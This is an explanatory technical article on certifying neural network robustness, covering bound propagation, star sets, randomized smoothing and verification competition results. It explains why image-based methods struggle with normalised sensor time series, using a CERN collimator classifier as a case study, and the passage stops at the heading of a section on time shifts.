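# Robustness verification for time-series and tabular neural networks, and why methods built for images fall short

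## What a robustness certificate is and how image verifiers compute one

A neural network is a mathematical function whose coefficients, called weights, are learned from examples. Networks that classify photographs accurately will often change their answer when someone alters the picture too slightly for a person to notice. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example. Robustness verification tries to rule out such changes by proof. The proof, called a robustness certificate, shows that a network's output stays acceptable for every input in a stated set around a given one. This set is called the perturbation set.

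Testing cannot prove that a network is robust. An attack algorithm searches the perturbation set for an input that changes the network's answer, but if it finds none, a better algorithm still might. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked safe. The share of test inputs that survive a given attack, called the robust accuracy under attack, is therefore an upper bound on the share that are truly robust.

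Most certification methods were developed for image classifiers, but much of the data that industry feeds to neural networks comes as time series or tables. A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as the temperature of a bearing every second. When several sensors record together, each measured quantity is a channel. A network usually reads a window, which is a fixed-length stretch of all channels, so 30 time steps from 14 sensors make one input of 420 numbers. A table record is one row of a table, such as a loan application with an income in dollars, an age in years and a type of housing from a short list. How well image methods carry over to these inputs depends on the assumptions built into those methods, which are easiest to find by following how one certificate is computed from start to finish.

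### Local robustness

An image classifier computes one score per label and returns the label with the highest score. Write f_j(x) for the score of label j, and take an image x₀ whose top label is c. The classifier is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if c keeps the highest score everywhere within distance ε:

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other label j and every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

The property is local because it concerns one image and its neighbourhood. A certificate for this image carries no information about the next one.

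Two ways of measuring the distance are most common. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so the perturbation set is a box in which every pixel may move by up to ε independently of the others. A typical ε is 2/255, which lets each pixel shift by up to two levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Under the ℓ2 norm, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so one pixel can change a lot if the rest change little. Cohen and colleagues note that, with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels in one pixel, 80 in each of ten pixels, or 8 in each of a thousand.

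The largest possible radius is the distance to the nearest input with a different label. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that computing this distance exactly is NP-complete for networks with the ReLU activation, the function max(y, 0) that many networks apply after each layer. The computation time can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so many tools instead compute a smaller distance within which they can prove that the label stays the same. The largest distance that a certificate covers for a given input is that input's certified radius.

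A certificate does not show that the label is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with another label, and that an adversarial example can receive one just as a clean image can. They imagine a classifier that returns the same label everywhere with a constant expectation of 0.75, which is useless even though every input gets a certificate. Researchers have the correct labels for test data, so they report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at a given radius. In operation the correct labels are unknown, but the certificate still guarantees that the network would have returned the same label on the undisturbed input, provided that the disturbance stayed within ε.

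### Soundness and completeness

A verifier takes a network, a perturbation set and a property, and returns one of three answers: proved, violated (with a counterexample), or unknown. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

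Complete verifiers take longer to run than incomplete ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, the early complete verifier Reluplex can take several hours to verify one input to a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Their method, CROWN, is sound but incomplete, and it computes a certified bound for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

### Interval bounds and linear bounds

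CROWN is a bound propagation method, which passes lower and upper bounds through a network layer by layer to enclose its outputs. An example with two inputs and two neurons can show how this works and why the kind of bound matters.

Let the inputs be two pixels with values x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and let ε = 0.2 in the ℓ∞ norm. Then x₁ ranges over [0.4, 0.8] and x₂ over [0.2, 0.6]. The neurons compute

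y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, followed by h₁ = max(y₁, 0) and h₂ = max(y₂, 0).

The network has two labels, with scores A = h₁ and B = h₂ + 0.2. At the original image A is 1.0 and B is 0.4, so the network returns label A. A certificate has to show that the margin A − B stays above zero over the whole box.

Interval bounds treat each quantity separately. The sum y₁ lies in [0.6, 1.4] and the difference y₂ in [−0.2, 0.6]. After the ReLU, h₁ lies in [0.6, 1.4] and h₂ in [0, 0.6]. Score A is then at least 0.6 and score B at most 0.8, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.2 and the proof fails.

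It fails because the intervals omit the fact that the two neurons share their inputs. Score A reaches 0.6 only when x₁ is 0.4, and score B reaches 0.8 only when x₁ is 0.8, so no image can produce both scores.

Linear bounds keep that information by expressing every neuron in terms of x₁ and x₂. The first neuron is positive over the whole box, so h₁ equals y₁. The second has a range that straddles zero, from l = −0.2 to u = 0.6, so its ReLU has a bend inside the range. A straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u) lies above the bent curve:

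h₂ ≤ u/(u − l) · (y₂ − l) = 0.75 (y₂ + 0.2).

Replacing a nonlinear function by simpler bounds that contain it is a relaxation. Substituting it into the margin gives

A − B ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75 (x₁ − x₂ + 0.2) − 0.2 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.35.

Most of the x₁ term has cancelled. The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.10. This lower bound on the margin is positive, so the certificate holds. The true minimum is 0.20, so the straight-line bound is still only half the true value.

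Zhang and colleagues turn this calculation into a general procedure that works backwards from the output. At each layer, it replaces every activation with a line above or below it, depending on the sign of the weight that multiplies it, and collects the coefficients. At the input layer, this leaves a linear function of the pixels, whose minimum over the perturbation set has a closed form. For the ℓ∞ norm, the minimum is the function's value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, here 0.5 − 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.10. The procedure also covers curved activations such as the sigmoid and tanh, because any curve on a bounded range fits between two lines. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, required the upper and lower lines to be parallel. Choosing them separately raised the certified bounds by up to 26% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

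The lines depend on l and u, and they are looser when the range between l and u is wider. Looser lines in early layers therefore widen the ranges in later ones, so the bounds get looser with depth.

### Branch and bound, and star sets

If the constant in score B were 0.35 instead of 0.2, the linear bound would be −0.05, too low to prove the property, although the true minimum is 0.05. Branch and bound solves this by splitting the problem at the ReLU's bend, y₂ = 0. Where y₂ is positive, h₂ equals y₂, and the margin is 2x₂ − 0.35, which is at least 0.05. Where y₂ is negative, h₂ is zero, and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.35, which is at least 0.25. Both bounds are positive, so the property holds. Once a verifier has split every neuron with a bend in its range, the network is linear on each piece, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. With n such neurons there can be 2ⁿ pieces, but good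 verifiers avoid most of them by choosing carefully which neuron to split next and by dropping a piece as soon as its bound is positive.

A more geometric method uses star sets. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) defines a star set as a centre plus a weighted sum of direction vectors, with linear constraints on the weights. The box in the example has centre (0.6, 0.4), directions (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2), and weights α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1. The linear layer changes the centre to (1.0, 0.2) and the directions to (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.2), but leaves the constraints unchanged. Both neurons still depend on the same two weights, so the new star describes the layer's output exactly. At the bend, the exact method splits the star in two, one part with the constraint α₂ − α₁ ≤ 1 and the other with α₂ − α₁ ≥ 1. An approximate version keeps one star and encloses the bend with extra constraints.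 Together, the final stars give the reachable set, which is all outputs that the network can produce from the perturbation set. The tool paper *NNV* (2020) explains that stars are used because they are easier to map through a linear layer and cut with a half-space than general polyhedra. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) extends the method to convolutional networks, the standard design for images.

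The gap between these methods is large on real networks. Tumlin and colleagues compared them on ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. On 20 instances of one safety property, the interval bounds in a MathWorks library proved none. Approximate star sets, an incomplete method, proved ten, in 0.69 seconds on average. Exact star sets, a complete method, proved only eight because nine instances reached the 900-second limit.

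The strongest tools today combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes results for one such tool, α,β-CROWN, on image classifiers trained specifically for certification. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with ten labels, one network classified 83.54% of the test images correctly, and its certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 was 66.04%. For a network of the same design with ε = 8/255, certified accuracy was 35.49%. Across six networks and 60,000 test cases, 2,994 remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Even for images, then, certification covers only small changes to small pictures and comes with a noticeable loss of accuracy.

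### Randomized smoothing

The methods above require bounds for each layer, which get harder to compute as networks grow. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most frequent label. This procedure defines a new, smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to that classifier, not the original network.

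Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent label, and pB an upper bound on the probability of any other. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier keeps its label within the ℓ2 radius

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, and r is 0.64.

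The proof for two labels starts by shifting the input by δ, which shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Among all classifiers that return label A with probability pA on the original cloud, the one least likely to return A on the shifted cloud has a straight decision boundary at right angles to δ. It returns A on the shifted cloud with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). This probability stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the formula above with pB = 1 − pA.

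Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling, and the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. The number of samples also limits the radius. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that pA is at least 0.9931, since 0.9931 to the power 1,000 is about 0.001. For σ = 0.5 and two labels, this limits r to 1.23, however robust the classifier is.

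Smoothing scales better than other certified methods, and in 2019 it was the only one that worked on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The larger radii needed more noise, which lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

They also proved that the formula cannot be improved without knowing more about the network. If only the label probabilities are known, the set one can certify is exactly an ℓ2 ball. This suits pixels well enough, but it means that using Gaussian noise of equal strength on every input feature commits the user to a perturbation set that treats all features alike.

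### What image certification assumes

The standard image certificate rests on five assumptions.

- All inputs share one scale, so a single ε has the same meaning for each of them.
- The distance compares two images pixel by pixel, and a small distance is supposed to mean a harmless change.
- Preprocessing is a fixed affine map, which subtracts the same constants and divides by the same constants for every image, and so turns one box into another.
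- The layers are feed-forward: data pass through each of them once, and no layer receives its own earlier output.
- The network returns one label for one input, so the property to prove is a comparison of scores.

Verification research has already moved beyond some of these assumptions by covering controllers, object detectors and networks that output a number. Until recently, though, the fifth assumption was built into VNN-LIB, the standard file format from which tools read the properties they check. Ladner and colleagues note that its first version could not express a property that involves several applications of the same network. Version 2.0, which the competition introduced in 2026, can express such properties.

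### What the tools are tested on

The verification competition VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020 and is the best available record of what the field works on. Volunteers propose benchmarks, each a group of networks with properties to verify and time limits. The organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for an incorrect one. Benchmarks that get votes from at least half of the participants form the regular track, and the rest form the extended track.

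Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list 25 benchmarks, 16 regular and 9 extended. Sorted by the proposers' descriptions of the inputs, they fall into these groups:

| Input | Regular | Extended | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images, as pixels | 4 | 4 | CIFAR100, TinyImageNet, MetaRoom, CORA; ViT, VGGNet16, Traffic Signs, YOLO |
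| A few numbers or an image, from which a generator inside the network makes the image to be judged | 3 | 0 | cGAN, LinearizeNN, Dist Shift |
| Older benchmarks made harder, mostly images | 0 | 1 | Relusplitter |
| State of an aircraft, controller, power grid or computer system | 3 | 2 | ACAS Xu, cersyve, NN4Sys; LSNC-ReLU, ml4acopf |
| Synthetic test functions | 3 | 0 | SoundnessBench, TLL Verify Bench, SAT ReLU |
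| Sentences, as vectors | 1 | 0 | safeNLP |
| Sensor time series | 1 | 0 | Collins RUL CNN |
| No description | 1 | 2 | MalBeWare; Collins Aerospace, CCTSDB |

Of the 22 benchmarks with a description, 12 involve images. One, Collins RUL CNN, consists of sensor windows, from which networks estimate how long a mechanical part will last. No description mentions records that combine numerical and categorical columns. The count reflects what people chose to propose, so it doesn't measure difficulty. But tool developers tune their software to these benchmarks, so input types missing from them get little of that work.

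The competition is growing but has changed little in this respect. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports 20 benchmarks, and the 2026 edition has 30, with 24 in the regular track. The 30 include all 25 from the previous year and five new ones: a set of image classifiers, two variants of ACAS Xu, an adaptive cruise control and "smart turn multimodal", which has no description yet. Collins RUL CNN supplies 62 of the 3,618 instances, under 2%.

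Thirteen tools entered in 2026. α,β-CROWN scored highest, followed by Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List. The results also show that software implementing a sound method can still give wrong answers, so relying on a certificate means trusting the program as well as the theorem. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Rounding is part of the difficulty. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another.

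Models for time series often contain recurrent layers, which carry a state from one time step to the next, or attention layers, which weigh all time steps against each other and form the core of the Transformer architecture. In the competition reports, the developers of two leading tools, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, list both recurrent networks and Transformers as supported. NNV handles recurrent networks, but Tumlin and colleagues state that its newest version does not yet handle attention. Other tools support fewer designs. In 2024 NeVer2 supported only feed-forward ReLU networks, and in 2026 the newcomer Bright covers fully connected and convolutional ones. Tumlin and colleagues also compare sixteen tools in a table, which marks three as supporting recurrent networks. The table has no row for attention, so it can't be used to check the developers' claims about Transformers.

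A tool may also accept a layer without computing useful bounds for it. The competition's test of attention uses images and is relatively easy. The two networks in the ViT benchmark have two and three layers, and the proposers replaced a standard normalisation step with a simpler one to keep verification feasible. Even so, an earlier tool, Marabou, was found to be unsound on this benchmark in 2024, because the external solver behind it could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected. None of the 25 benchmarks of 2025 lists recurrent layers among its network types, so the competition has no comparable test for them.

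## Sensor noise, normalisation and padding

A convolutional network that takes sensor windows as input has the same kinds of layers as an image classifier, so a verifier built for images can usually load it. But a box with a single ε for all inputs does not correctly describe how the network's inputs can change, because sensor readings come in different units, one disturbance often reaches several sensors at once, and many pipelines rescale each window by its own mean and standard deviation.

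### Sensor faults as weighted directions

Suppose a machine has a temperature sensor accurate to 0.5 °C and a vibration sensor accurate to 0.02 mm/s. An ε of 0.5 for both channels covers the temperature error but lets the vibration reading move by 25 times its real error, while an ε of 0.02 covers the vibration error but almost none of the temperature error. Dividing each channel by its standard deviation doesn't solve this, because ε then represents the same fraction of every channel's standard deviation, and sensor error may not be the same fraction in every channel.

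Separate limits for each channel help, but they still define a box in which every reading moves independently. Many real disturbances are more regular. A miscalibrated sensor is wrong by about the same amount at every time step, and a fluctuation in the supply voltage can move several channels together. To describe such faults, we can write the disturbed window as a centre plus weighted directions:

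x = x₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ.

Here x₀ is the recorded window, each direction v is also a window of numbers, and each weight α ranges from −1 to 1. Such a set is a zonotope, which is a star set whose weights are constrained only by their ranges. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as a list of linear expressions with shared weights. These expressions pass through affine layers exactly, as in any star set.

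The number of weights depends on the fault. A window of 630 time steps and two channels has 1,260 readings, and the common faults need the following:

| Fault | One direction consists of | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offset | the same error at every step of one channel | 2 |
| Linear drift | a ramp from zero to the largest error in one channel | 2 |
| Gain error | one channel's recorded signal times the largest relative error | 2 |
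| Common-mode noise | an error at one time step in both channels, scaled to each | 630 |
| Independent noise | an error in a single reading | 1,260 |

Offset, drift and gain errors need only six weights in total, so a verifier can split the weights' ranges into small pieces and prove the property on each piece. PyRAT's developers say in Ladner et al. that it uses this strategy on small problems. Noise on every reading is harder to verify because it needs hundreds or thousands of weights.

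Adding the faults together ignores the fact that a gain error also multiplies the noise. If the gain error is at most 2% and the noise at most 0.1, the missing product is at most 0.002, so increasing the limits on the independent noise by that amount will cover it.

Star sets can also describe slowly changing noise, because linear constraints can link their weights. For example, limiting the difference between consecutive common-mode weights to 0.1 rules out jagged patterns that the physical process could not produce. This takes 1,258 inequalities, two for each of the 629 pairs of neighbouring steps.

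Ladner and colleagues note that VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express the linear constraints that define such sets, but version 2.0 can. A simple workaround for zonotopes is to add an affine layer in front of the network that takes the zonotope's weights as inputs and computes the disturbed window. The perturbation set of the enlarged network is then an ordinary box, with every weight between −1 and 1, which any verifier accepts.

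The competition's sensor benchmark, Collins RUL CNN, uses a simpler noise model. Its robustness properties perturb 2 to 16 of a network's 400 to 800 inputs by 5% to 40%. This models a few bad readings better than noise across a whole window.

Faults that start at an unknown time fit the weighted form poorly. In a dropout, a sensor returns zero for a while. If we know which stretch is missing, the disturbed window is a single point, and we can check robustness by running the network on it once. One channel of 630 steps has 198,765 possible stretches, so checking robustness to any single dropout in either channel would take about 400,000 runs. Noise on the remaining readings makes this much slower, because each point becomes a set that must be certified separately. At one second per certificate, certifying all of them would take about four and a half days for one window.

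Scattered missing samples are harder to handle, since five of them can fall in one channel in about 800 billion ways. A single zonotope could cover all these cases by letting every reading range between its recorded value and zero, but it would also contain the window in which the whole channel is zero. A stuck sensor, which keeps repeating its last value, is easier because there are only 629 possible starting times per channel, and for each one the disturbed window is a linear function of the earlier readings. Clock errors, which shift readings in time, need a different kind of perturbation set.

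### The crystal-collimator classifier at CERN

Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, applied such a noise model to a classifier in use at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. A crystal collimator is a bent crystal that steers stray particles from around the beam into an absorber. It works only within a small range of angles, which operators find by rotating the crystal while two monitors record beam losses, one near the crystal and one at the absorber. When the crystal captures the particles, which physicists call channeling, losses usually fall near the crystal and peak at the absorber.

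The classifier labels each window of the two signals as "channeling", "no channeling", or "partial well", a weaker and undesirable trapping effect. A false "channeling" label can end the scan at a poor angle, and missing real channeling requires another scan. Alignment uses low-intensity beams, so the risk to the machine is small, but beam time is scarce and CERN wants to automate more of the work.

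The network is one-dimensional and convolutional, so its filters slide along the time axis instead of across an image. It has two convolutional layers with 256 and 160 filters, an average over all time steps, and a final layer that computes three scores. Experts labelled the 1,689 windows used to train and test it.

Preprocessing first z-normalises each channel by subtracting its mean over the window and dividing by its standard deviation. It then pads any window shorter than 630 steps to that length with zeros on the left.

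Fink and colleagues distinguish two sources of noise. The electronics disturb each monitor separately, while fluctuations of the beam reach both at once. In their main test, the disturbance of channel c at time t is

δ(t, c) = s(c) · [0.10 · u(t) + 0.02 · w(t, c)],

where s(c) is the channel's standard deviation in the recorded window. The weights u and w range from −1 to 1. The first is common to both channels and the second is not, so a full window has 630 × 3 = 1,890 weights. The researchers chose the two limits from the noise in ordinary recordings and regard them as a conservative upper bound.

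Because of the shared weight, the two channels can move apart by at most 0.04 standard deviations, although each can move by up to 0.12. A box with the same limits on each channel would let them move apart by 0.24. The permitted pairs fill about 31% of that box at each time step, and over 630 steps the fraction is practically zero. Opposite movements are also the most likely to make this classifier wrong, since channeling makes one signal fall and the other rise.

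The model may allow too little noise in windows where the signal is flat. Its limits are proportional to s(c), so they shrink in these windows, but electronic noise does not necessarily shrink too.

Attack libraries normally perturb the network's input, which here is the normalised and padded window. Fink and colleagues prove that the perturbed inputs always include impossible ones. For any window in which both channels vary, and any ε above zero, the box of radius ε around the normalised window contains a point that no signal can produce. The proof needs only the definition of z-normalisation, whose output always has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Raising one reading of the normalised window by less than ε gives a point inside the box whose mean is no longer 0, so it can't be the normalised version of any signal.

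Real signals cannot produce almost any of the points in the box. The conditions on mean and standard deviation are two equations per channel, so the windows that real signals produce lie on a surface with no volume. The padded positions must also stay exactly zero.

To keep attacks on this surface, Fink and colleagues put an extra layer in front of the network. It takes the 1,890 weights, builds the disturbed signal, normalises it with that signal's own mean and standard deviation, and applies the padding. Standard attack software can then search over the weights, keeping each within a fixed range. They used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the network's error and moves it back whenever it leaves the permitted set. They ran the attack in two libraries, Foolbox and ART, on 296 test windows. Without any disturbance, the classifier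 labels 93.9% of these windows correctly.

They also ran attacks that ignored parts of the problem. After each attack, they rebuilt the candidate signals and checked whether the signals respected the padding and each channel's limits, and whether the signals changed the deployed classifier's label. The table gives robust accuracy under attack before and after this check.

| What the attack perturbs | Library | Before check | After check |
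| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal, with the full noise model and preprocessing | Foolbox | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| The same | ART | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Signal, with mean and standard deviation frozen at their recorded values | ART | 0.777 | 0.868 |
| Signal, and the padded zeros too | ART | 0.716 | 0.919 |
| Signal, with one ε and no shared noise | Foolbox | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| Normalised window, with one ε and no regard for padding | Foolbox | 0.095 | 0.767 |

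The naive attack in the last row appeared to succeed on 268 of the 296 windows, but only 69 of these successes passed the check. An engineer who relied on the first figure would have discarded a usable classifier.

A wrong perturbation set can also make the classifier look more robust than it is. When ART could alter the padded zeros, the classifier's robust accuracy after the check was 0.919, compared with 0.838 under the correct attack in the same library. The first attack missed 24 windows that the correct attack could break, probably because it searched positions that no sensor can affect. Checking candidates afterwards removes false alarms but can't recover counterexamples that the search never found.

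The fifth row shows the effect of shared noise. Its attack respects normalisation and padding but lets the two channels move independently, which lowers robust accuracy from 0.794 to 0.669, a difference of 37 windows. The check doesn't change this figure, presumably because it tests each channel's limit but not the link between them. The same gap may explain why the naive attack's final figure of 0.767 is slightly below 0.794.

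These are all attack results, not certificates. Foolbox broke 13 more windows than ART, although both ran the same algorithm with the same settings on the same problem. At most 79.4% of the windows are robust under this noise model, and the true share could be much lower.

The same caution applies to the defence Fink and colleagues tried, which was to train the finished network further on windows they attacked during that training. They compared the retrained network with the original at three noise levels, each given as a limit for shared noise followed by a limit for independent noise.

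| Noise limits | Original network | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.939 | 0.943 |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.872 | 0.919 |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 0.794 | 0.862 |
| 0.20 and 0.04 | 0.392 | 0.578 |

The gain of 18.6 percentage points at the largest noise level came without losing ordinary accuracy. But the researchers trained and tested the network with the same kind of attack, and another kind might find more errors. They also found that one disturbance can mislead the classifier over several consecutive overlapping windows.

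### Interval bounds for a normalised window

Fink and colleagues did not attempt a certificate, because z-normalisation contains a variance, a square root and a division, each of which needs special rules in a verifier. The simplest rules go wrong, as a window of three readings shows.

Suppose a window contains the readings 2, 4 and 6, and each can move by up to 0.5. The mean is 4 and the population standard deviation is 1.63, so the normalised window is (−1.22, 0, 1.22).

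Under interval arithmetic, the mean lies in [3.5, 4.5]. The third reading lies in [5.5, 6.5], so its difference from the mean lies in [1, 3]. The difference lies in [−3, −1] for the first reading and [−1, 1] for the second. The squared differences lie in [1, 9], [0, 1] and [1, 9] for the three readings in order. Their average is between 0.67 and 6.33, so the standard deviation is between 0.82 and 2.52. To bound the third normalised value, interval arithmetic divides the smallest difference by the largest standard deviation, and the largest difference by the smallest standard deviation.

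| Quantity | Interval bounds | True range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | [3.50, 4.50] | [3.50, 4.50] |
| Third reading minus mean | [1.00, 3.00] | [1.33, 2.67] |
| Standard deviation | [0.82, 2.52] | [1.22, 2.05] |
| Third normalised value | [0.40, 3.67] | [0.98, 1.37] |

The last interval is already eight times too wide before it enters the network. The upper bound of 3.67 comes from combining a third reading far above the mean with a standard deviation of 0.82, but a reading that far from the mean would make the standard deviation larger.

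If the readings can move by 1 instead of 0.5, the ranges for all three distances from the mean include zero. The lower bound on the standard deviation is then zero, although the true value never falls below 0.82, so the method gives no upper bound on the quotient. Software often adds a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, but this hardly helps verification. With a constant of 0.00001, the upper bound on the third value is still about 1,265.

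*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) describes the same failure in networks that process text and use layer normalisation, which applies the same formula to the numbers inside a layer. For larger perturbations, the ranges of many differences from the mean crossed zero, which lowered the lower bound on the standard deviation and raised the upper bound on the output.

Better rules recover some of the lost precision. Subtracting the mean is an affine operation, so linear bounds and zonotopes handle it exactly. This narrows the third value in the first example to [0.60, 2.45], which is still nearly five times too wide. The remaining error comes from the squares, the square root and the division.

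*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that normalisation also prevents any value in a window of d readings from exceeding √(d − 1) in size. The other values must offset a large one to keep the mean at zero, and their squares use up part of the fixed sum of squares. With three readings the limit is 1.41, which cuts the interval to [0.60, 1.41]. With 630 readings the limit is 25, which is far too high to be of much use.

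For long windows with modest noise, a different rule can bound the normalised values. Adding noise to a signal changes its standard deviation by at most the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise changes each reading by at most 0.12 standard deviations, as in CERN's main test, the window's new standard deviation is between 0.88 and 1.12 times the old one. Any reading's distance from the mean changes by at most 0.24 old standard deviations, so a reading with a normalised value of 1 stays between 0.76/1.12 = 0.68 and 1.24/0.88 = 1.41. These bounds are loose but usable, and they show that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't have to produce an extremely wide range of values when the noise is small compared with the signal.

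Z-normalisation also makes verification easier. A constant offset raises every reading and the mean equally, so it disappears when the mean is subtracted. A gain error multiplies the standard deviation and each reading's distance from the mean by the same positive factor, so it cancels in the division. The small constant under the root makes this second cancellation slightly inexact. Any classifier behind this step is therefore robust to both faults, of any size, with no need to examine the network. If a pipeline pads with zeros before normalising, however, the zeros enter the mean and an offset no longer cancels.

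A verifier's bounds may not account for these cancellations. Plain interval bounds treat a shared offset of up to 0.5 as independent noise, and return [0.40, 3.67] for a value that is always 1.22. A zonotope represents the offset with a single weight, which cancels when the mean is subtracted. But a gain error of up to 10% still gives [1.00, 1.50] if the verifier bounds the standard deviation and the distance from the mean separately before dividing.

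Freezing the mean and standard deviation at their recorded values, 4 and 1.63, makes preprocessing affine, as it is for images, but a certificate for the frozen pipeline may not cover every signal within the permitted noise. In the example, the second normalised value would range over ±0.31. Readings of 1.5, 4.5 and 5.5 are within the permitted noise, but normalising them with their own mean and standard deviation gives a second value of 0.39, so the certificate wouldn't cover them. The frozen pipeline's normalised box also contains windows that can't occur.

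### Forecasters and current verifiers

Forecasting models often contain the same operations twice. One such method, RevIN, normalises each channel of the input window with that window's own statistics. After the network forecasts on the normalised scale, RevIN multiplies the forecast by the standard deviation and adds the mean back. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) describes RevIN as widely used, but its experiments suggest that several of the method's components are redundant or even harmful. *FreDN* (2025), a forecasting model that uses RevIN, adds a learned scale and shift for each channel, and adds a small constant to the variance before taking the square root. *NoRIN* (2026) gives a general form in which the rescaling may be any invertible function. A nonlinear function would need its own bounding rules.

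The second step makes interval bounds even looser. On the three-sample window, a trivial forecaster that repeats the last reading returns the third normalised value. Undoing the normalisation gives exactly the third reading, which is between 5.5 and 6.5. Interval bounds multiply [0.82, 2.52] by [0.40, 3.67] and add [3.5, 4.5], which gives a forecast between 3.8 and 13.7.

Subtracting the mean from the input removes a constant sensor offset, but adding the mean back to the output restores it, so a temperature sensor that reads 2 °C too high raises its own forecast by exactly 2 °C.

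Some verification software can already bound the required operations. auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, derives bounds automatically for general computational graphs. If an operation is missing, users can write its bounding rules themselves and wrap it in a form that the library can read, as described in auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* guide. α,β-CROWN can also split nonlinear functions other than ReLU during branch and bound, using a method from *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024). LeanDojo's *TorchLean API* documents interval rules for square roots and reciprocals. Interval rules alone would produce bounds like those in the table above.

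There is little evidence that any tool handles normalisation well at realistic sizes. None of the thirteen tool descriptions in Ladner and colleagues mentions normalisation by an input's own statistics. The competition's Vision Transformers use batch normalisation as a simpler substitute for layer normalisation. Batch normalisation applies constants fixed during training, so it is affine when the network runs. Tumlin and colleagues list batch normalisation among the layers that NNV3 supports, but they list no normalisation that depends on the individual input. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) includes layer normalisation in a benchmark of basic layers, but those layers have only 2 to 10 inputs.

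The CERN network would be hard to verify even without normalisation, because its two convolutional layers produce 262,080 values that pass through a ReLU, compared with 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network. A verifier could use the rule for small noise to enclose the normalised window in a box and pass that to the network, but the box would lose the links between readings that the noise model was meant to capture. Fink and colleagues leave better rules to future work.

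Another option is to change the model's normalisation. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* removed the division by the standard deviation but kept the subtraction of the mean. The certified bounds became significantly tighter, while accuracy fell slightly on one text dataset and rose slightly on another. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) tested BandNorm, which replaces the division with separate limits on the positive and negative parts after subtracting the mean. BandNorm was the best trainable replacement in tests on models trained from scratch, but its developers no longer recommend it for large models. Removing the division is riskier for a sensor classifier, because it also removes the classifier's automatic robustness to gain errors.

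Randomized smoothing avoids the bounding problem, since it can add noise to the raw signal and treat normalisation, padding and network together as one classifier. However, it struggles with large perturbation sets. If all 1,260 readings may move by 0.12 standard deviations, the ℓ2 radius has to be at least 0.12 × √1260 = 4.26 standard deviations. With 1,000 samples and two labels, smoothing can certify a radius of at most about 2.46 times the standard deviation of the added noise. The noise would therefore have to be at least 1.7 times as large as the signal's own variation, which would obscure most signals. Linear drift in two channels is much easier to handle because it has only two weights. The required radius is √2 times the largest expected drift, so random drifts with a standard deviation of 0.57 times that drift could be enough, provided that the classifier gives almost all of the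 noisy copies the same label.

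## Shifts and stretches in time

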